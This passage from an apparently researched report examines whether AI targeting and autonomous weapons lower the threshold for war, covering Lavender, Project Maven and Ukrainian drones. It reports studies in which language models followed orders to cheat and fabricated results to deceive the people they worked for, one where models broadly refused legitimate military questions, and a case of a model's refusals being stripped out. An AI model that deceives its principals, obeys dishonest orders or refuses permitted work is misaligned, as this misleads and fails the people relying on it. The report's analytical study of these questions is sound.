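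The researchers attribute the pattern to deniability, since someone who turns a dial towards profit gets a false report without asking for one. Deniability does not explain the drop from 95 to 75 per cent, which the researchers had not predicted, because a person who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has explicitly asked for a lie. Perhaps writing a dishonest rule once is easier than entering false results one after another.

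The figure of 15 per cent is close to what chance would produce. Only one of the dial's seven positions, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14 per cent of the time. But random settings would also have put only 14 per cent at the profit end. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial chose that end, at least twice the share expected by chance. Many people were therefore cheating on purpose, though the scoring may exaggerate the difference between the dial and the training data.

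These two studies have a more serious limit when applied to war. They compare delegating to a machine with doing the job oneself, but a general's usual alternative to sending a machine is ordering a soldier.

### The same order to a person and to a machine

In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a chatbot. By their own account, they asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and the share did not differ significantly between the human agent and the chatbot.

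In the fourth study, 695 people earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income, and 35 per cent of whatever they declared went to the Red Cross as a tax. On average, they wanted the human agent to declare 85.0 per cent of their income and the machine 82.9 per cent, a statistically significant but tiny difference. There is little sign, then, that people give less honest orders to machines than to other people when they have to put those orders into words.

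The human and machine agents differed much more. The researchers recruited 975 people to carry out the dice instructions and offered them up to 50 cents for doing what the instructions' writer wanted. Of those told to cheat fully, 42 per cent did so, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 did so 93 per cent of the time. In January 2025 the researchers gave 55 such orders to four models. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied in 98 per cent of cases, and Meta's Llama 3.3 in 79 per cent.

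In the tax task, 26 per cent of human agents and 61 per cent of machine agents obeyed an order to cheat fully. However, a breakdown by Köbis and colleagues shows that 35 per cent of each group refused outright and declared the whole income. The remaining 39 per cent of humans cheated only partially, compared with 4 per cent of machine agents. A soldier who fires but aims to miss resists an order in a similar way, and replacing that soldier with a machine would remove this quiet resistance too.

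The researchers also tested three warnings: a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting dice is dishonest, and a flat prohibition on misreporting. Each warning appeared either in the operator's standing instructions to the model or at the end of the user's order. In the dice task, GPT-4, the oldest model, mostly refused to cheat after any of the warnings. The other three models mostly kept cheating unless the flat prohibition came at the end of the user's order. That safeguard is impractical because a user who wants to cheat will not add it, and nobody can list every possible offence in advance.

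All four models are out of date, but newer ones have not become reliably honest. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools. The models typically guessed results or fabricated files, and instructing them not to do so reduced this only a little. In *DecepEval* (2026), a model working on an aviation safety task found that a source it relied on had been superseded and that no valid authorisation was available. It recorded the change but kept its earlier conclusion. These models were deceiving the people they worked for, which is a different fault from obeying a dishonest order. A weapon with that fault might continue an attack after its authorisation had lapsed.

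### Who gets the blame

People might also delegate to escape punishment. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested whether this works in an experiment with 149 people at a German university. Participants solved logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine a stranger's pay. The delegate was another participant for about half of them and an algorithm with the same error rate for the rest. The stranger could raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to 40 points, worth four euros.

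Strangers were generous on average, even towards people whose choice had cost them money. In the machine group, choosers gained an average of 8.5 points when their own answer had failed and 13.0 when the machine's had. In the human group, they gained 7.3 points when their own answer had failed and 8.3 when the other person's had. Only the difference in the machine group was statistically significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people evade punishment.

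But they did not test whether the two gaps differed from each other. A calculation from the published p-values suggests that a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five. The participants also did not exploit the leniency. The share who delegated was 56 per cent with a machine and 46 per cent with a person, which is not a significant difference, and people delegated mainly when they doubted their own answers.

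Later experiments with other designs have had mixed results. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who involved an AI in dividing money gave the recipient significantly less. They chose whether to involve it, so some may have planned to keep more anyway. But prosocial people, who would normally be expected to give more, were more likely to involve the AI. Military cadets who played drone operators in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) reported feeling less responsible when an AI supported them, even though they still made each decision to attack.

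The experiment closest to war suggests the opposite. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a story adapted from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. A general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. Some respondents read that the pilot was an experienced human and others that it was an autonomous system.

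Respondents held the machine less responsible than the human pilot. But they held the general more responsible for sending the machine than for sending the human, by 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations depending on the country. The total blame given to the general and the pilot was about the same whether the pilot was a human or a machine. A commander who sent a machine to avoid blame would therefore get more of it than if he had sent a soldier, though still less than a human pilot who dropped the bombs.

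Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people blame an AI more when they see it as having a humanlike mind. An army facing blame for a massacre may therefore have a reason to describe its weapon as intelligent and independent.

### From cents to lives

The percentages from these experiments cannot be applied to killing. Cheating on the dice could earn a participant only 25 cents, and the loss fell on a research budget. Most people are far more reluctant to kill someone than to misreport a die roll, so a dial that overcomes their reluctance to cheat may have no effect on their reluctance to kill. There is a hint of this in the tax task, where the loss fell on a charity, and both people and machines were less likely to obey orders to cheat fully than they had been with the dice.

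Soldiers also take orders from someone who can punish them, and they serve beside comrades who depend on them. The human agents in the dice study had never met the person giving the order and risked 50 cents at most. Milgram's volunteers mostly obeyed a man in the same room, so soldiers may refuse less often than these agents did. Replacing them with machines would then change less. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency and outcome processing* describes an experiment in which military and civilian participants could give a "victim" painful shocks, either by choice or on the orders of a ranked officer or a civilian. Researchers could adapt it by letting participants pass the order to a machine, to test whether delegation adds anything to the effect of rank.

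Rules of engagement look more like the explicit rules in the first study, where three-quarters of participants who had to write such rules stayed honest, than like the dial. But software could include a similar dial if it let a commander set how certain a system must be that someone is a fighter before it attacks. Lowering that setting a little would kill more civilians without anyone having ordered a civilian's death. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview *Tempted to cheat?*, the researchers recommend designs that make it "harder to hide behind the machine". Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. A record of every setting would help, but it would deter a commander only if somebody with the power to punish him read it.

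The studies with written orders are the best guide to how machines would change commanders' behaviour, because commanders already delegate to people. Those studies found little or no difference between what people asked of machines and what they asked of other people. The case that machines will obey orders people would refuse is stronger, because it does not depend on how the commander feels.

### Refusal as a restraint

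Military law in many countries requires soldiers to refuse a plainly criminal order, such as an order to shoot prisoners, but many obey anyway. At My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, American soldiers murdered hundreds of villagers. A few refused to fire, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed to protect some of the survivors. His protests to his superiors helped stop the killing.

A leader who expects officers to refuse an order may never give it. In the model from the beginning, the prospect of refusal lowers p, the chance of success. Suppose, as an illustration, that drone crews would obey a criminal order as often as the human agents obeyed an order to cheat on the dice (42 per cent), and that an autonomous weapon would obey as often as GPT-4 did (93 per cent). The effective drone had an even chance of success and a total cost of 25. With a human crew, p falls to 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.21 and the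 leader's threshold rises to 25 ÷ 0.21, or about 119. With the autonomous weapon, p is 0.5 × 0.93 = 0.465 and the threshold is about 54.

Delegation could therefore lower the threshold even though remote control has already removed the danger to the attacker's own side. This effect is limited to orders that human crews would resist. If one crew refuses, a commander can give the order to another, so refusals restrain a government only if they are common or expose the order.

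### Machines built to refuse

Engineers could answer that they can build refusal into these weapons. A weapon with a rule against firing on surrendering soldiers would not break it out of fear or to avenge a friend. Such a weapon could be better than a human soldier in cases where soldiers commit crimes against their commanders' wishes.

Commercial language models already refuse many requests about military subjects. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions that US Army veterans had written to be realistic but likely to be refused. OpenAI's GPT 5.2 refused 95 per cent of them and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus 45 per cent. The questions were requests for information, not orders to attack, and the veterans considered them legitimate. The models seem to have refused because of the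 subject, without assessing whether anyone was planning a crime. Refusing this broadly would make a model less useful to an army without making it more ethical.

FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that develops military models, and they argue that such models should never refuse. They altered one of their own models and raised the share of the veterans' questions it answered from 3 per cent to almost 70 per cent, which shows that a model's owner can remove many of its refusals.

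Buyers may not want machines that can refuse orders. When Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent based on its past reports, people preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models this kind of choice mathematically, with each type of AI becoming more or less common depending on how many people adopt it. A defence ministry has better reasons than a player in a dice experiment to buy a machine that can refuse. It may fear rogue officers, war crimes trials or the loss of allies, but it will also worry that the weapon might refuse a lawful order mid-battle.

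A ministry could lock the rules so that field commanders cannot change them, but the ministry itself still could. A government planning a crime with human soldiers has to persuade or frighten many people, any of whom may refuse or reveal the plan. With autonomous weapons, one software update could remove the rules from a whole fleet, and outsiders would have to inspect the weapons after every update to know whether the rules were still in place.

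## AI that recommends targets to human officers

A targeting support system only proposes targets, so an officer can still refuse. How much this restrains the use of force depends on how many proposals the officer has to judge, how much time there is for each and what the rules allow. According to Israeli officers, all three changed within weeks in Gaza.

### Lavender

In *‘Lavender’*, the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) described a system of that name which the Israeli army used after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. The investigation appeared in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call. Abraham's sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting.

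By their account, engineers gave the software data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it learned which traits they shared. It then looked for the same traits in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed wing. A book that Abraham attributes to the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, mentions traits such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. People who scored above a cut-off became potential targets.

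The length of the list therefore depended on where the army set the cut-off. *'Lavender'* reports that the software marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. One officer said that when targets ran short, the army attacked people with lower scores. Participants in the dishonesty experiments cheated most when they used a dial, and an adjustable cut-off resembles that dial.

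The Conversation describes two programs besides Lavender. Habsora proposed buildings to bomb, and "Where's Daddy?" alerted the military when someone on Lavender's list came home, often to his family.

Early in the war, officers could adopt Lavender's list without checking why the software had chosen a person or looking at the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was a man. The officers also said that the army allowed a strike on a junior militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians, and that it sometimes allowed more than 100 for a senior commander.

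The Israeli military denied much of this. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently under international law and the army's own rules. The six anonymous officers could be wrong about practice elsewhere in the army, and the army has an obvious interest in denying their story. The accounts conflict less over the software than they first appear to, since a database that ranks people could fit either description. They conflict most over whether analysts examined each target, which outsiders cannot check.

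### What the software changed and what the army decided

If the officers' account is right, the Israeli army became willing to kill people when it was less sure who they were, when they mattered less to the enemy, and when more bystanders might die. Each of these changes weakens a commander's reasons for killing a particular person.

Software clearly increased the supply of targets. The former Israeli chief of staff Aviv Kochavi said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war a machine produced 100 a day. The book from Unit 8200 called for such technology to remove a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. But a longer list does not by itself mean a lower threshold. If software finds a rocket launcher that the army would always have bombed had it known the location, the army uses more force, but for equally strong reasons.

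The list of people also grew because the army changed its policy on whom it would bomb at home. Abraham's sources said that before the war, it had reserved this for senior commanders. After 7 October it extended the practice to every member of the armed wings, however junior. Under the old policy, the software would have had far fewer people to list. But the new policy would have had much less effect without the software, because analysts working by hand could hardly have named tens of thousands of junior militants within weeks.

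Keeping the checks brief was also mainly a choice. Officers told Abraham that the army approved general use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent of them correct. The army did not have to conclude from this that 20-second checks were enough. Still, the software made that choice easier, because its measured accuracy was reassuring and it produced more names than the existing staff could handle. It may also have made killing feel different. One officer who had lost people on 7 October told The Guardian, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier."

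Software had the least influence on the rules on civilian deaths. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that on the afternoon of 7 October 2023, Israel's military leaders let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. In earlier Gaza wars, officers could sometimes risk five and only rarely ten or more. The leaders gave the new order about two weeks before the army approved Lavender for general use, so the software cannot have caused it. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its conduct was lawful. The deadliest attack in Israel's history and its leaders' aim of destroying Hamas are enough to explain the looser rules.

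### A thousand proposed targets

To see how much the reviewers' work matters, suppose software identifies 1,000 people as militants, 10 per cent of them wrongly, and reviewers never reject a correct identification.

| Errors that reviewers catch | Strikes approved | Strikes on the wrong person | Share of strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| A tenth | 990 | 90 | 9.1% |
| Half | 950 | 50 | 5.3% |

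A reviewer who only checks that the target is a man will miss every man wrongly listed because he shares a militant's name or has inherited a militant's phone, so reviewers may catch closer to a tenth of the errors than half. A list of 37,000 people with the same 10 per cent error rate would include 3,700 by mistake. Catching a tenth of these errors would leave 3,330, and catching half would leave 1,850, although the army did not bomb everyone on the list. The error rate also depends on the cut-off score. If the army measured 90 per cent accuracy at one score and then attacked people with lower scores, more than one in ten of those extra people were probably not militants.

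The army could have reviewed targets more thoroughly. At 20 seconds each, one officer can review 1,000 targets in about five and a half hours. At an hour each, the review would take 25 officers a 40-hour week, which is little work compared with carrying out 1,000 air strikes. Some cases would need much longer than an hour, and trained analysts are scarce in wartime, but it is still hard to argue that the technology forced the army to check so little.

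Human review also does not protect bystanders when the target is correct. If the rules allow 15 civilian deaths per strike, they would permit up to 13,500 civilian deaths in the 900 strikes on real militants. That maximum is 150 times the 90 people whom careless reviewers would mistakenly leave on the list. In Gaza, the rule on civilian deaths probably mattered more than the software's error rate.

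### Project Maven

The American military began earlier with Project Maven, which trains software to recognise people, vehicles and other objects in drone video, and brings intelligence from many sources together on one screen. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) describes an American special forces raid in October 2019 on the hideout of the Islamic State's leader in Syria. During the raid, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, and helicopters killed two farm workers and tore off the arm of a third man, Barakat, who later said they had been on their way home. The American military rejected his claim. Without the software, nobody would have seen the vehicle, though a person decided that it was a threat.

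Maven reached Somalia in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises Shabibi's comparison of the two years before that with the two years after:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to American forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

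Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The remaining 19 deaths reflect strikes that were deadlier on average. These figures do not support the hope that AI would spare civilians, but they are poor evidence that it endangered them, because the rules for strikes had already been loosened. According to Informed Comment (2018), the looser rules behind the 2017 surge of strikes in Yemen also covered parts of Somalia. They came about nine months before Maven. Shabibi also accepts that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon discloses too little to establish what AI did.

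The same secrecy covers more recent operations. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations has accused the United States and Israel of using AI against his country both in June 2025 and in the war that began in February 2026. Only the later war has much public detail. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that the United States carried out 13,500 strikes and that Maven supported almost all of them. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours.

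One of the places hit that day was a girls' school in the city of Minab, where 156 civilians died, 120 of them children. Press reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not published its own findings. An outdated record can mislead planners just as easily without AI, but software increases the number of records they act on in a day, which leaves less time to notice that one is old.

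The war also showed a limit to what finding targets faster can achieve. In July the American commander in the region reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but Iran kept fighting. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

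If Feldstein is right, targeting software could affect whether a leader starts a war as well as how it is fought. In the model at the beginning of this report, the crewed mission had a total cost of 75 and an even chance of success, which gave a threshold of 150. If the software persuades a leader that the chance is 75 per cent, the threshold falls to 100. If the real chance is still even, the leader will then attack for aims worth between 100 and 150, which are not worth enough to justify the attack. There is no public evidence that Trump reasoned this way about Iran.

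### Experiments with random and faulty advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested it in a simulated drone mission. The researchers first reminded volunteers that a mistake could kill children. The volunteers then saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each one marking enemies or civilians. One image reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteers had to recall whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times.

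| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed the decision to fire or hold fire when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct identifications before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct identifications after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The volunteers followed the robot even though it had told them it could be wrong, but they had no way of knowing that it was guessing. They were unsure of their own answers and, in the online experiment, thought the robot was better at the task than they were. Deferring to the robot would have been sensible if it had been better informed. Holbrook's team did not test a human adviser for comparison, so the experiments do not show that people trust machines more than they trust colleagues.

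The advice also made people less accurate without making them more willing to kill. The odds of switching from firing to holding fire were about twice the odds of switching from holding fire to firing, which Holbrook and colleagues take as a sign that people were reluctant to kill even in a simulation. If the volunteers initially identified equal numbers of targets as enemies and as civilians, random advice would have reduced the number of missiles they fired.

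In a much larger experiment comparing advice from machines and people, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide within seven or ten seconds whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Respondents then received a right or wrong opinion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

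Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. They switched more often for the human analyst than for the AI when the adviser had had extensive testing and training, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in training. Knowing a little about AI seems to make people trust its advice more, while knowing a lot seems to make them warier. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most.

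The 23 per cent is not comparable with Holbrook's figures because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with the respondent, who therefore had no reason to switch. Switching is also an imperfect measure of automation bias, since the adviser is meant to help respondents correct wrong answers.

### Cadets and officers

People with military training have behaved less consistently. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone operators and decided whether to attack, with and without AI advice, in either 15 seconds or 4. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated their responsibility for the decision at 75.2 on average without AI and 69.1 with it. Having less time also lowered their ratings, but only by about two points.

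Feeling less responsible did not visibly change participants' decisions. They attacked in 96 per cent of the cases where an attack was clearly justified, 2 per cent of those where it was clearly wrong and 60 per cent of the dilemmas in between. Salatino and colleagues expected time pressure to make people rely more on the AI and decide differently as a result, but they report that neither time pressure nor AI affected the share of attacks. With 36 participants, they could easily have missed a small effect.

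In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers in Australia video clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops. The trainees could fire a remote gun by clicking a mouse. Some clips carried labels like those of real object-recognition software, and some of the labels were false. Neither correct nor false labels significantly affected whether the trainees decided correctly. The researchers had warned them that labels might be wrong, which could explain part of this result.

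The Australian trainees could also look for themselves, whereas Holbrook's volunteers could no longer see the symbol when the robot spoke. It seems plausible that people rely on a machine most when they have nothing else to go on. A drone crew watching labelled video is in a similar position to the trainees. An officer with 20 seconds to consider a name on Lavender's list has less to go on than Holbrook's volunteers, who formed their own judgement before hearing the robot's. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring people to deliberate before they see a machine's recommendation. A similar rule reduced excessive trust in AI in an experiment on planning healthy meals, but Holbrook and colleagues did not test the rule on decisions to kill.

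### Advice that protects civilians

Advice can also push people towards restraint. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant. They then faced an imaginary war with five options, ranging from saving all the soldiers while four million civilians died to saving all the civilians while six million soldiers died.

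When the assistant advised keeping total deaths as low as possible, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. When the assistant then advised protecting civilians instead, 28 of those 30 changed again. Of the cadets with a robot assistant, 49 per cent changed their first answer, compared with 48 per cent of those with a human. The cadets may partly have been trying to please the researchers, but their answers suggest that the content of the advice matters more than whether a machine gives it.

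Information about bystanders can have a similar effect. In *What I don't know can hurt you*, Danielson, Conway and Vonasch ran five experiments with 2,204 people, asking whether a pilot should bomb a dangerous target if the bomb would also kill a bystander. Few people approved when they knew the bystander was an innocent civilian, but more than twice as many did when they didn't know who the bystander was. Software that identified civilians near a target could therefore make officers more reluctant to strike, while a list that shows only the target leaves everyone else unidentified.

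Correct labels do not always prevent mistakes. In one set of clips, the Australian trainees made more mistakes when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle, which means they often shot someone they should have spared. A correct label did not significantly reduce these mistakes.

Armies also have to want such warnings. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians and so do not get them. The effect of a warning would also depend on the rules. With a limit of 15 civilian deaths, the rules would have given the officer no reason to call off the strike even if the software had correctly reported a mother and four children in the house.

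## Weapons that select their own targets

An officer with a machine-made list can still reject any name on it. In two attacks in Ukraine, nobody could reject the target, because the drones had no link to an operator when their software took over choosing it. The evidence is thin for the first attack and fairly good for the second.

### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a test from about two years earlier, in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), they then switched to a "Terminator mode", cutting their communications and using onboard AI to find and attack targets. Kokhanovskyy said of the area they searched, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" (Castellanos-Jankiewicz,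 *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, 2026).

People decided to attack, picked the area and the time, and accepted in advance that anyone there might die, so they stayed in what Heyns calls the "wider loop." The software chose which soldier or vehicle each drone would hit.

Nobody watched the attack. Kokhanovskyy said there was "no connection to the drone at all", and Tom's Hardware reports that piloted drones flew over afterwards to see what the ten had hit. The tally was "a couple of soldiers, one truck". This account depends on Kokhanovskyy's word alone, and he has a commercial interest. Small Wars Journal notes that he wants Ukraine to relax its ban on full autonomy in the last stage of an attack, and that he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua says the military allegedly ran the test, but the government has not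 confirmed it.

If the account is true, autonomy probably did not change the decision to attack. Both armies were already firing at each other's soldiers on that front with artillery and piloted drones, and the later flights show that piloted drones could reach the area at least some of the time. But autonomy did take away the soldiers' chance to surrender. A Reaper crew can hold fire because a scene looks wrong, as some of Campo's interviewees had done, but a quadcopter set to attack everything it recognises will keep attacking unless someone has programmed it to recognise raised hands.

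Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks these were probably the first people killed by autonomous drones. But long before then, machines were killing people whom nobody had selected. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons by how they work, not by how sophisticated they are, so its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) counts landmines among them. Unlike a mine, which stays where someone buried it, a drone can search for people.

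### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed two men in their forties and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of the attack. The operators had programmed the drone, a cheap fixed-wing model called a Molniya, to fly to the petrol station. On the final approach, software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks was supposed to pick the exact point to hit.

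The drone never reached that point. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that it failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and blew up near people sheltering below. The three victims died because the drone crashed on its way to a place that people had chosen, as a cruise missile or a piloted drone might also have done. The software did not select them or mistake them for something else. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the incident the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Her description of the weapon is fair, but the deaths are little evidence of how well its software tells people from propane tanks.

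The Molniya drones that struck the city carried video cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and the group of about six that included the lethal drone gave off no radio signals. In the wreckage, investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its contents were not encrypted, so they could examine the terrain images the drone used to stay on course and the code that listed what it should attack.

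The code is stronger evidence of autonomous targeting than the missing antenna, since a missile flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need an operator either. One would expect to find a list of target types only in a weapon that makes some of its own targeting choices. Nearly all of this evidence reached the public through Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in presenting Russian weapons as reckless. They showed reporters two wrecked drones with the computers still inside, but the newspaper published no picture of the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians.

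Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", and asks who intended the deaths. But the operators chose to attack a particular petrol station in a city, where anyone could expect to find civilians. The software was meant to refine the aim by a few metres.

Autonomy could still have affected that decision if jamming had kept piloted Molniyas away from the station. Ukraine says Russia began testing the autonomous version over Zaporizhzhia in May. Counting attacks on the city's petrol stations before and after that month would be one way to check. If the total rose without a matching fall in attacks by missiles and other drones, autonomy would have added targets that Russia had previously left alone.

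### A war already under way

Neither case is much evidence about whether these weapons make states more willing to start wars. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 with soldiers and crewed tanks and aircraft, and it expected to win without machines that choose targets. By the time of the Bakhmut test, both countries had been fighting and taking losses for more than two years.

Those costs change the calculation for each further attack. An enemy already retaliating with most of what it has can do little more in response to another drone flight, so R, the expected cost of retaliation in the model, is close to zero, whereas a leader in peacetime has to consider the full cost. Armies at war therefore attack for small gains with whatever weapon they have, and a drone that attacks two soldiers and a truck has not made anyone noticeably more willing to fight.

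The weapons also seem to be more a result of the war than a cause of it. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation from November 2026, reports that a Russian drone manufacturer told the defence ministry in 2023 about talks with an AI team on guidance for small attack drones. Until recently, both sides used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to targets that an operator had already picked. According to Meduza, Ukraine is now testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select their own targets, though nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

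Autonomous drones could later affect whether governments start using force. When the fighting stops, several armies will have large stocks of these drones and know how to use them, and the next dispute will show whether their governments behave differently from governments without such drones.

### What autonomy adds to remote control

Autonomy can reduce L, the expected deaths on the attacker's own side, for Ukrainian and Russian operators near the front, but it cannot make a Reaper crew in Nevada any safer. The first row of the table describes an operation near the front in which jamming stops most flights and one operator is expected to die. Each of the next four rows changes one factor, and the last row makes all of those changes together. The numbers are again invented.

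| Operation | p | M | wL | R | Threshold for V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted drones near the front | 0.2 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 150 |
| No operator in danger | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 15 | 125 |
| Fewer operators to train and pay | 0.2 | 6 | 5 | 15 | 130 |
| No radio link to jam | 0.4 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 75 |
| Attack harder to trace | 0.2 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 125 |
| All four changes | 0.4 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 40 |

Losing the radio link has by far the largest effect, because doubling p halves the threshold whatever the costs are. Part of this gain has little to do with selecting targets. Molfar and AIN point out that in the 1980s the American Tomahawk cruise missile already navigated by comparing camera images with stored ones. Both armies in Ukraine also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam and which leaves a person in control. Autonomous target selection adds an advantage only where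 the cable is too short and the target might have moved since launch, so that a drone flying to fixed coordinates would miss it.

Launching more drones also raises p. If each drone has a one-in-ten chance of getting through, ten drones together have a 65 per cent chance that at least one does (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Flying ten remotely controlled drones at once takes roughly ten pilots and ten working radio links, whereas one person can launch ten autonomous drones. But the 65 per cent figure assumes that the drones fail independently. If they all run the same software, the same decoy may fool all ten, which would bring the chance back down towards one in ten.

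The lack of a witness is harder to quantify. Small Wars Journal warns that a drone without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes unlawful attacks easier to deny. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that nobody can establish afterwards what such a drone saw. In Zaporizhzhia, though, investigators got a list of intended targets from the drones, which they could hardly have done with a piloted drone whose operator was in Russian-held territory. Encryption would keep investigators from reading such lists, but it would not have hidden for long which country was attacking Zaporizhzhia.

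Deniability matters more in peacetime, when fear of retaliation restrains leaders most and a drone with no radio signal to trace could lower R. But without a signal, the attacker can't watch the strike. Kokhanovskyy's team had to send other aircraft to learn whether the test had worked, and a commander in the same position might not find out that the drones had hit friendly troops.

Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* observes that autonomous weapons widen the gap in time, place and thought between deciding to use force and seeing its results. Like the volunteers in Milgram's pilot study, someone who launches ten quadcopters into a blank area of the map cannot see or hear the victim.

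### A game between major powers

*Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation at the RAND School of Public Policy, deals directly with starting wars. It came out in July 2026 but was submitted in August 2023, before either of the Ukrainian cases. It uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others will do, to model a confrontation between major powers over a third country.

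The dissertation finds that autonomous weapons could make war more likely in three ways: by improving the attacker's prospects of success, reducing the economic cost of fighting, or increasing its political benefits. In this report's terms, these effects raise p, lower M and raise V, respectively. None is guaranteed, and each would give America's competitors only a marginally stronger incentive to attack.

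A simpler game with invented numbers shows how the other side's weapons come in. Suppose a major power wants a neighbouring country that it values at 100, and that attacking would cost it 50. It has a 90 per cent chance of winning if the United States stays out and a 40 per cent chance if the United States joins in. If q is the probability that the United States joins in, the attack pays when

90 − 50q > 50

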